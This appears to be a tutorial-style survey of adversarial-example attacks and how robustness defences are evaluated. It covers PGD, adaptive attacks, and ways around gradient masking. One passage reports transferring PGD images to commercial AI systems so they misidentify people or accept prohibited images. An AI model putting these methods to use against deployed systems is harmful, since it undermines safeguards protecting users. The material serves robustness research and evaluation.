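# Adaptive attacks in robustness evaluation, and when projected gradient descent is enough

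## What does it mean to measure robustness by attacking a model?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-studied cases are images. An attacker shifts the pixel values of a correctly labeled photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier returns a different label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with provable robustness, traces the systematic study of the problem to independent work by Battista Biggio's group, which treated it as a security question, and Christian Szegedy's group, which found it in deep image classifiers and coined the name.

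Researchers have since proposed many defences, which are changes to a model or its training meant to make it harder to fool. The usual way to measure a defence is to attack it. If the attack fails, either the defence works or the attack was weak, and an evaluator can't tell which from the score alone. The field's main answer to this problem is the adaptive attack, which an evaluator builds against one particular defence. For one family of defences, adversarial training, a standard attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) may already work almost as well as an adaptive one.

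### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an image $x'$ as adversarial if its distance from an image $x$ with true label $y$ is small and the model gives $x'$ a label other than $y$. The threat model, which describes what an attacker wants, knows and may change, specifies how to measure the distance and how small it must be.

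*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because nobody can properly test a claim of robustness without one. An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and every defence would fail. The threat model should also state the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack requires a particular wrong label. The designer of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that are classified as harmless.

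For images, the limit on changes is usually a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, which caps the norm of the change $\delta = x' - x$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes. The two norms allow different kinds of change. For example, each photograph in the CIFAR-10 dataset has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, which we can scale to run from 0 to 1. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the attacker can change every number by up to about 0.03. Under an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, the attacker can change a single number by 0.5, or all of them by about 0.009 each.

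Nobody expects real attackers to stay within such budgets. Carlini and colleagues call the threat model "highly limited" but defend it because it is precise enough to test, and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. Evaluators must also stay within the budget, because breaking a defence with changes larger than its stated $\varepsilon$ does not refute its designers' claim, though it may reveal something useful.

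The attacker's knowledge matters just as much. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, its weights and its defence. A black-box attack assumes much less, perhaps only the ability to submit inputs and see the resulting labels. Evaluators mostly work in the white-box setting, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the enemy knows how the system works. A system may still depend on a secret, as encryption depends on a key, but Carlini and colleagues ask that the secret be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the model. A defence can meet these requirements by drawing fresh random numbers at every prediction, so long as the attacker knows their distribution. Adding the same random vector to every output fails because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the output the model would have given without it from the output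 it gave.

Computing time is usually not part of the threat model. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defence that takes ten seconds per image to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

### Robust accuracy, and why an attack can only bound it from above

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when the attacker makes the worst change the budget allows. For $n$ test images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ and a classifier $f$,

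$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right].$$

The bracket with the bold 1 equals 1 when the model's label is right and 0 when it is wrong. The minimum runs over every permitted change, so an image scores 1 only if the model labels it correctly under all of them. An image that the model misclassifies unchanged scores 0, since $\delta = 0$ is among the permitted changes. Brau and colleagues give the same definition as a probability over the distribution of inputs, which the average over a test set estimates. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the definition reduces to clean accuracy.

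An attack estimates that minimum by trying some of the permitted changes, perhaps a few thousand out of an astronomical number. The minimum over those few can't be lower than the minimum over all of them, so the accuracy measured after an attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A single successful change shows that the model is not robust on that image, but if the attack finds none, one may still exist among the changes it didn't try.

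*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) shows the upper bound on robust accuracy falling as the attack gets stronger. They attacked one CIFAR-10 network, which had 87.3% clean accuracy, at $\varepsilon$ = 8/255. A one-step attack left 56.1% of the test images correctly classified, seven steps of PGD left 50.0%, and twenty steps left 45.8%. The network was the same each time, so the 56.1% was an overestimate, and the 45.8% may be one too.

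The true value is hard to compute. A digital image has a finite number of permitted changes, but far too many to check one by one. With pixel values stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255 and a budget of 8, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 values, which makes roughly $10^{3780}$ pictures. Better methods use the structure of the network. Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once we fix which units pass their input through and which output zero, the remaining problem is linear and easy to solve. But a network with $k$ such units can have up to $2^k$ combinations, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids exponential time in the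 worst case. Their solver pruned enough combinations to prove some properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each.

These programs, called verifiers, have improved a good deal since then, but they remain far from routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe neural network verification as an open problem. One of the competition's benchmarks uses vision transformers, a common modern image architecture. Full-sized ones are so hard to verify that the benchmark's proposers cut them down to two or three layers and under 80,000 parameters. The budget is 1/255, an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR-10, and each tool gets 100 seconds per image. The organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must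 produce the input that causes it, which anyone can then check by running the network.

Many verifiers solve a simplified problem and accept that they will miss some images that are in fact robust. The share they do certify is a lower bound. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, combine the two sides: if a verifier certifies a fraction $C$ of the images and an attack succeeds on a fraction $E$, then

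$$C \le \text{robust accuracy} \le 1 - E.$$

For one small network trained on handwritten digits, certification gives a lower bound of 36% on robust accuracy and an attack gives an upper bound of 48%, so the true value lies between them. For most networks of practical size, no useful lower bound exists, and evaluators have only the upper bound from the attack.

### From one gradient step to many

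Random changes to an input seldom cause an error, so a good attack needs a way to choose which changes to try. Checking whether the label is right doesn't provide one, because the result stays at 1 until the attack succeeds and then jumps to 0. Attackers therefore maximise a surrogate loss, a smooth quantity that tends to rise as the model gets closer to an error. They usually use the training loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Its gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. An attacker who has the weights can compute this gradient with about as much computation as one step of training.

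Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used it in the simplest possible way. Suppose the loss were a straight-line function of the input near $x$. A change $\delta$ would then raise it by the sum of $g_i\delta_i$ over all pixel values, where $g_i$ is the gradient entry for value $i$. If no $\delta_i$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in size, the best policy is to move every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. That is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

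$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\right).$$

The function sgn returns +1 for positive entries and −1 for negative ones. Under this formula, each pixel contributes little, but the contributions all push the same way and their sum grows with the number of pixels, which is why invisible changes can do so much harm. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, FGSM finds the exact worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ raised the error to 99%.

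Deep networks are only roughly linear, and only close to the starting point. A large step along the gradient at $x$ can overshoot or head off in a poor direction. PGD takes smaller steps and measures the gradient again after each:

$$x^{0} = x + u, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)\right).$$

Here $u$ is the random start, a change drawn uniformly from within the budget, and $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps. The step size $\alpha$ is the distance each pixel value moves per step. The projection $\Pi$ returns the image to the allowed region. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, it clips each pixel value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original and to the valid pixel range.

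Suppose a pixel value is originally 100 on the 0–255 scale, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. The random start puts the value at 105. Its gradient entry is positive, so the value moves to 107 and then to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. It stays there unless the gradient entry changes sign, in which case it drops to 106. The sign can change because every other pixel value is moving in the same way at the same time. A restart runs the whole procedure again from a new random $u$. For an $\ell_2$ budget, the attacker usually steps along the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and projects by shrinking any $\delta$ that is longer than the budget.

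### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training loop. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM, giving equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on attacked ones, and the error of one digit classifier on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues replaced FGSM with PGD and wrote the aim as a min-max problem. For $n$ training images it reads:

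$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i).$$

Each image $x_i$ gets its own change $\delta_i$, chosen from within the budget to make the loss on that image as large as possible. The attacker solves this inner maximisation, and the trainer adjusts the weights to minimise the resulting loss. In practice the two steps alternate. For each batch of training images, the program runs PGD against the current weights, replaces the clean images with the attacked ones, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 with a budget of 8. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, shows that under certain smoothness conditions, lowering the loss at the worst-case input also lowers the worst-case loss. ReLU networks do not quite meet these conditions and PGD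 does not quite find the worst case, so the support for the method is experimental: the adversarial loss falls steadily during training.

PGD only approximates the inner maximum, and the loss it finds can be no higher than the true worst-case loss. As Brau and colleagues note, adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss and comes with no guarantee. Much of the argument for using PGD as a test depends on how close it gets to the maximum, which is an empirical question.

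### Adaptive attacks and the worst case per image

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence has been completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and restricted only by the threat model. This requires more than white-box access. Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs a stock attack with default settings has made a white-box attack but not an adaptive one. The stock attack may fail for reasons unrelated to robustness, such as gradient masking, where the defence makes gradients useless but adversarial examples still exist. If the designers then change the defence, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive, and the evaluation needs a new one.

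Evaluators often run several attacks, and the result depends on how they combine them. Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly. Attack A makes it misclassify images 1 to 4, and attack B makes it misclassify images 3 to 6.

| Attack | Images broken | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| B alone | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| Worst case per image | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 40% |

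The right figure is 40%, because a real attacker can choose the attack to suit the image, and six of the ten images have a known adversarial example. Reporting the lowest score of any single attack would give 60%. Even 40% is an upper bound, since a third attack might break image 7. To calculate it, the evaluator takes the minimum score over attacks for each image, then averages over images. Carlini and colleagues recommend this but concede that in practice the strongest single attack often gives nearly the same number. The same rule applies to restarts, so an image counts as robust only if it survives every one of them.

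## Why is surviving known attacks not evidence that a defence works?

A defence that stops existing attacks may have achieved nothing. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) explains why by comparing such a defence to a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. The obvious attack is to shift every letter back by 13. If the designer switches to 14 places, that attack stops working, but the messages are as easy to read as before because the attacker can shift by 14 instead. The designer could keep changing the cipher for a very long time and beat the previous attack each time.

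In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) state an informal "no-free-lunch theorem" that for any proposed attack, someone can build a defence that stops it and still isn't robust. An easy example for PGD is an ordinary classifier with every pixel value rounded to the nearest multiple of 4 before classification. Rounding is flat with occasional jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and so is the gradient of the whole model. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, which here is zero, so the image never leaves its random starting point. Random changes that small seldom alter a label, so the evaluator would report a robust accuracy close to the clean accuracy. Yet an attacker with a budget of 8 can push every rounded value two steps up or down, which is plenty to fool an ordinary classifier.

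How much a failed attack tells us depends on how often it would have failed anyway. Suppose that a share $p$ of proposed defences are robust, that attacks always fail against those, and that they fail against a weak defence with probability $q$. Then

$$P(\text{robust}\mid\text{attack fails})=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,q}.$$

If $p = 0.5$ and known attacks miss nine in ten weak defences ($q = 0.9$), surviving those attacks raises the probability that the defence is robust from 50% to only 53%. If the evaluator builds attacks for the particular defence and they miss one weak defence in ten ($q = 0.1$), surviving them raises it to 91%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much $q$ matters.

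Ordinary research practice pushes $q$ towards 1. Designers can usually run the known attacks while they work, and they change the defence until those attacks fail. The defence has then been fitted to its own test, so its score is no more informative than a model's accuracy on its training data. Athalye and colleagues similarly compare a final adaptive attack to an evaluation on held-out test data. Carlini and colleagues add that researchers chose the default settings of existing attacks by trying them on existing defences, so the settings may well be wrong for a new one. They also warn against testing an adversarially trained model only with the attack used in training. A model trained on a weak attack such as FGSM can learn gradients that point in a useless direction around each image, so FGSM fails even though the adversarial examples still exist.

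Another defence that survives known attacks also adds little that is new. By 2018, Carlini had counted more than 200 papers on defences, and the defences in well over half of them already held up against an attacker restricted to existing methods.

### Three ways to hide a gradient, and how attackers get around them

The rounding defence is an example of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from a defence's design, and they found three kinds.

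Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding or JPEG compression. The countermeasure is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes two passes through a network, a forward pass that produces the output and a backward pass that works out how the output depends on each input value. BPDA runs the real defence on the forward pass and puts a smooth stand-in for the troublesome step on the backward pass. If a preprocessing step $g$ returns an image close to the one it received, the simplest stand-in is to pretend that $g$ does nothing:

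$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

Against the rounding defence, the attacker rounds the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the rounded image, and applies the step to the unrounded one. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack may need more steps. If the attacker also uses the stand-in instead of real rounding on the forward pass, the attack works far worse or not at all, presumably because it then targets a different model from the defended one.

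Thermometer encoding, one of the defences in the 2018 study, is an example. It turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Most small changes to the pixel don't change the row. The designers wrote their own attack for encoded images, which left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 0.031$ (about 8/255). Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to replace each jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0%. The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80%. BPDA cut that to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding, because the model had been trained only against a weaker attack.

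Random gradients come from defences that make a fresh random choice at every prediction. A step that raises the loss under one draw may lower it under the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) has the attacker maximise the average over draws. If $t$ is the random transformation, the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients, which the attacker estimates from $k$ samples:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[f(t(x))\right]=\mathbb{E}_t\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right]\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

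One defence resized each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and padded it at random to 331, which gives about 12,500 possible patterns. Its designers thought attacking that many patterns was computationally impossible, but EOT samples only some of them. It reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model erred ten times out of ten. Ten samples per step were enough to break another defence, which randomly switches off units inside the network.

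Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence feeds an image through a network many times, because the gradient of the whole chain is a product of one factor per step. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003 and a hundred factors of 1.1 to about 14,000, and neither is much use to an attacker. Defences that "purify" an image, by moving it step by step towards images that are typical under a generative model, often have this property. The attacker can then change variables by writing the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is differentiable and produces only images that the purifier $g$ leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. The attacker searches over $z$ using the gradient of the classifier's output $f(h(z))$ and does not have to differentiate through the loop. Athalye and colleagues call this reparameterisation.

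Masking can also arise unintentionally. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read marks on ballots, traces zero gradients to rounding in the computer's arithmetic. The trained models were so confident that their outputs rounded to exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the other. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in fully differentiable models. An evaluator therefore can't rule out masking by checking the design for non-differentiable steps such as rounding.

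### The record of published defences

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples so that a system could reject them. The paper considered an attacker who doesn't know that a detector exists, one who knows what kind of detector it is but not its weights, and one who knows everything about it. Even against the first attacker, six of the ten methods did significantly worse than their designers believed. Against the third, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

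One detector was a second neural network, trained to tell natural images of handwritten digits from attacked ones. It was 98% accurate when the attacker ignored it. To get past it, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into a single classifier with an extra class for "adversarial". If $Z_i$ is the classifier's score for digit $i$ and $D$ is a detector score that is positive for suspicious inputs, the extra class gets the score

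$$(D+1)\cdot\max_j Z_j.$$

When $D$ is positive, this exceeds every digit's score (as long as the largest digit score is positive), and the merged classifier outputs "adversarial". When $D$ is negative, it outputs a digit. A standard attack that targets a wrong digit must now fool both networks at once. It succeeded every time, and the average $\ell_2$ size of the change it needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. The detector had learned to recognise one attack's output, and a new attack's output need not look the same.

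The 2018 study by Athalye and colleagues comes closest to a full survey of defences. They took the defences accepted that year at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, and excluded two that came with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security, which left nine. They attacked each within its designers' own threat model, running 100 to 10,000 steps as needed. They used the full test sets of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they used 1,000 images and the harder, targeted form of attack.

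| Defence | Gradient problem | Dataset and budget | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 0.031 | 0% |
| Cropping, compressing or rebuilding the image | Shattered, partly random | ImageNet, $\ell_2$ 0.005 | 0% |
| Detector based on distances to neighbouring inputs | Shattered | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 0.031 | 5% |
| Randomly switching off units | Random | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 0.031 | 0% |
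| Random resizing and padding | Random | ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend (purification) | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (purification) | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST, $\ell_2$ 0.005 | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | None found | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 0.015 | 15% |

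The $\ell_2$ budgets in this table are averaged over pixels, so they are not comparable with those quoted earlier. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially. Defense-GAN maps each image to the nearest one that a generative model can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images the model can produce, so accuracy would have fallen to 0% if the mapping had been perfect. The actual mapping was imperfect, which made that attack fail, but a second attack using BPDA succeeded 45% of the time.

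Adversarial training with PGD kept 47% accuracy under attack, close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had measured. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below the claimed level, and they believed that the method does not obfuscate gradients, partly because gradient attacks on it succeed on many images. Cascade adversarial training, which generates part of its training data by attacking an earlier model, also kept its claimed accuracy, but that accuracy was much lower.

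According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and got around all thirteen using existing techniques. Most of the defences were no more robust than an undefended model. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed the results. The designers had often reused an attack built for an earlier defence, so it was not adapted to their own.

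In these three studies, 30 of the 32 defences were less robust than their designers had reported, and the other two were forms of adversarial training. The 32 were not a random sample, so this isn't a failure rate for defences in general. However, Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen before they knew the results, and they report on every one.

The same thing happened with graph neural networks, a neighbouring field that had not taken up adaptive testing. These networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, and an attacker fools them by adding or removing links. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022) surveyed 49 defences, found that virtually none had faced an adaptive attack, and built adaptive attacks for seven of the best known. Under these attacks, most of the seven defences were little or no better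 than an undefended network, and some were worse. A first working attack took about half an hour for one defence and three days for another.

### Has the pattern persisted?

Recent results suggest that a defence can survive PGD and still fail against an adaptive attack, though some defences survive both. *Keep It Real* (2025) examines defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One such defence, Hyperprior, kept 78.84% accuracy under white-box PGD. Its accuracy fell to 10.94% under BPDA when the attack computed gradients as if the defence left the image unchanged, and to 0.98% when it used a neural network to approximate the defence. Two other compressors, designed to produce realistic-looking images, lost only a little accuracy under the same adaptive attacks. The study found no sign that realism adds to gradient masking, so those two may offer some real robustness,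 though a better attack could still break them.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) concerns a defence whose original evaluation missed its gradient masking. Two existing tests would have exposed the masking. One was to plot the loss around an image, which showed a surface so spiky that plain gradient descent was unlikely to succeed.

Researchers have had to evaluate diffusion purification several times. DiffPure, a defence from 2022, adds noise to an image, then uses a diffusion model (a generator that works by removing noise) to clean it up over dozens of steps. Storing every step to compute an exact gradient took too much memory, so the designers attacked the defence using an approximate gradient combined with EOT. This attack was adaptive, but later researchers showed that the approximation was flawed. *ADBM* (2024) reviews two improved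 attacks and finds both still insufficient. Stock attacks are not conclusive either. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks with preset parameters, succeeded less often against these defences than PGD with EOT. In April 2026, the literature review *Auto-ART* still listed incorrect gradients in diffusion purification among the open problems of gradient masking.

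The newest evidence comes from privacy research on model inversion attacks, in which someone with access to a face-recognition model tries to reconstruct recognisable faces from its training data. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, observe that researchers often test defences with one fixed attack at its published settings. They changed the attack's loss function and multiplied its learning rate (the size of its steps) by ten. On one standard face dataset, the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier matched to the right person rose from 10.5% to 69.2% for a defence called NegLS, and from 40.1% to 87.3% for another, Trap-MID. An undefended model scored 82.3% under the old attack, so Trap-MID's apparent protection had depended on the choice of attack.

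The undefended model's score also rose, to 96.9%, so part of the increase reflects a better attack on any model, and NegLS still leaks less than no defence. On a second dataset, NegLS's score barely changed, from 34.0% to 35.9%. However, Smith and colleagues made the same two changes for every model, and an attack built for one particular defence might do better still. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports the same kind of failure in defences for language models that look up documents before answering.

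### Objections to requiring adaptive attacks

One objection is that real attackers may not know the defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues concede in a footnote that an attacker is unlikely to know everything about a model, so non-adaptive attacks are relevant to security too. Carlini and colleagues reply with Kerckhoffs' principle, and they see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Stopping such an attacker is a bare minimum. The 2017 study of detectors included such an attacker only to show that some detectors failed even then. Its authors later regretted not saying so, because others had begun to cite the study in support of that threat model.

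Keeping a model's weights secret is also not much of a defence on its own. An attacker can estimate gradients by submitting inputs and watching the outputs, or can train a substitute model and use it to make adversarial examples that may also fool the target. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran plain PGD on publicly available image models and sent the resulting images to commercial systems whose weights and architecture they did not know, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In tests that aimed to make the systems misidentify people or accept prohibited images, the attacks succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time across six models. These results don't show that the attacks overcame a hidden defence, because nobody outside the companies knows whether the systems had one.

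Whether the objection holds depends on the purpose of the test. Someone protecting a single spam filter from people who can only send it emails may sensibly test against just that kind of attacker, and Carlini and colleagues accept that such an evaluation would look different. But many researchers want to know how a model behaves in the worst case, and they use attacks to search for failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A search that uses everything known about the system has a much better chance, and for this purpose it doesn't matter whether a real attacker would know as much.

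The other objection is that no finite number of failed attacks can prove a defence robust, because robustness means that no attack within the threat model can succeed. Carlini and colleagues agree, calling robustness a "negative goal", and ask for claims that an experiment could refute. One such claim is that a model keeps 90% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.031$ against an attacker with full knowledge, which anyone can disprove by finding enough adversarial examples within that budget. If the claim survives serious attempts to refute it, that gives reason to believe it, as with a scientific hypothesis. A mathematical proof would be better where one is available, but Carlini and colleagues note that a proof usually covers only the specific images someone has checked.

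This answer leaves open how hard an evaluator must try, and the thirteen defences of 2020 show that a designer's own adaptive attack can be far too weak. Carlini and colleagues attribute this partly to motivation. After spending months building a defence, its designers have to switch to trying as hard as they can to break it, and a mistake in the attack looks the same as a successful defence. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask designers to publish their code and trained models, so that people with no stake in the defence can attack it as well.

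## How is an adaptive attack built, and can the work be automated?

Papers that break a defence usually present only the attack that worked, leaving out how the attackers found it and what they tried first. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that this is one reason designers keep reusing old attacks that don't fit their defences. So for each of the thirteen defences they studied, they described the whole process in order, including failed attempts.

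### From reading the defence to a working attack

To build their adaptive attacks, Tramèr and colleagues first read each paper for reasons why the defence might still be vulnerable despite its good results. They then read the source code, which they could get for all thirteen defences, and often found it more useful than the paper's explanation of why the defence should work. From this reading, the attacker forms a hypothesis, for example that one layer ruins the gradient or that the designers' own attack maximised the wrong quantity, and tests it with a few quick experiments. The attacker then writes a loss that gradient descent has a fair chance of maximising, chooses a method for maximising it, runs the attack, and revises the loss or the hypothesis based on what goes wrong.

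The experiments don't always confirm the hypothesis. One defence, a generative classifier, draws random numbers at every prediction and combines four terms into a score for each class. Running PGD for longer didn't make the attack more successful. Random changes to the image with many restarts worked surprisingly well, and after a few thousand tries the model's accuracy on handwritten digits fell below 50%. The cause was the model's own random draws, rather than the sensitivity to image noise that this result first suggested. The draws made its scores so unreliable that it mislabeled even an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image until the model got it wrong. The designers could fix this by averaging over more draws, which would make each prediction slower.

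Tramèr and colleagues' main advice is to keep the attack simple. They start with plain gradient descent on a suitable loss and add to it only when that fails. A simple attack is easier to diagnose because it can fail for only a few reasons, whereas a complicated one might fail because of a bug, a badly weighted term or many other reasons. They attack the whole defence, including any preprocessing, if all of it is differentiable. If it has many parts, they look for the one or two that matter. The last step of one defence was to take the exponential of each output and then the logarithm of the result. This changes nothing mathematically but made the gradients numerically unstable, and removing it was enough to break the defence.

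An attacker with full access to the weights can also optimise without using the gradient. A score-based attack chooses its search direction using only the model's output scores, and a decision-based attack uses only the final label. Both were designed for black-box settings, but they can beat a white-box gradient attack when the defence masks its gradients.

Tramèr and colleagues also warn about defences combined with adversarial training. Several combinations turned out to be weaker than adversarial training alone, although designers often report that the combination is stronger than either part. The attack used in training was probably too weak, as with thermometer encoding. One such defence, ME-Net, hides random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 32% accuracy under attack, while the same network architecture keeps more than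 40% with adversarial training alone.

### Choosing a loss that measures success

Tramèr and colleagues call the loss function the key component of any adaptive attack. A loss can be hard to maximise, as with the masked gradients described earlier, or it can be the wrong thing to maximise. They call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, an attack can fail even if the optimiser always finds the highest value.

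Suppose a classifier gives each class $i$ a score $z_i$, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest one. An attacker might try to maximise the highest score among the wrong classes. But a change to the image that adds 5 to every score raises this loss by 5 and leaves the label as it was. The designers of a defence called asymmetrical adversarial training used a loss with this flaw. Subtracting the score of the true class $y$ fixes it:

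$$L_{\text{margin}}(x',y)=\max_{i\neq y} z_i(x') - z_y(x').$$

This margin loss is positive exactly when the model gets the image wrong, so an attacker who finds its maximum has found an adversarial example if one exists.

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is not strictly consistent when there are more than two classes. It equals $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives the true class. Suppose one permitted change to an image leaves the true class with a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes with 0.30 each, so the model still labels the image correctly. Another change leaves the true class with 0.45 and gives 0.55 to a single wrong class, so the model mislabels the image. The loss is 0.92 for the first change and 0.80 for the second, so a perfect optimiser would choose the first and the attack would fail. This seldom matters much in practice. According to Tramèr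 and colleagues, PGD with cross-entropy and PGD with the margin loss usually give results within a few percentage points of each other.

A consistent loss is harder to write when a defence can also reject an image as suspicious, because the attacker must then fool the classifier and the detector with the same change. Writing a consistent loss for one particular wrong label is often easier than writing one for "any wrong label". The attacker can therefore run a multi-targeted attack, which targets each wrong class in turn and keeps whichever attempt succeeds. Tramèr and colleagues list loss consistency as an issue in five of their thirteen evaluations.

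### k-Winners-Take-All

The designers of k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) masked gradients on purpose. Where an ordinary network would apply ReLUs to a layer's outputs, k-WTA keeps the $k$ largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. For a layer with outputs $v_1,\dots,v_N$,

$$\phi_k(v)_j=\begin{cases}v_j & \text{if } v_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest outputs,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

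In the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, $k$ is a tenth of the layer's size. Suppose the cut-off falls between an output of 1.01, which the layer keeps, and one of 1.00, which it sets to 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the second output to 1.02, the first drops from 1.01 to 0 and the second jumps from 0 to 1.02. Jumps like this happen in every layer, so the network's predictions change erratically as the image changes slightly.

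On CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon$ = 8/255, the designers reported 13.1% accuracy under attack for a normally trained network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. They ran gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. They also tried transfer attacks, which use images made to fool a separately trained copy of the network, and considered these the strongest black-box test. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because networks with the same architecture can differ a great deal internally if they start training from different random weights. Even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can hardly refute a claim of 50% accuracy.

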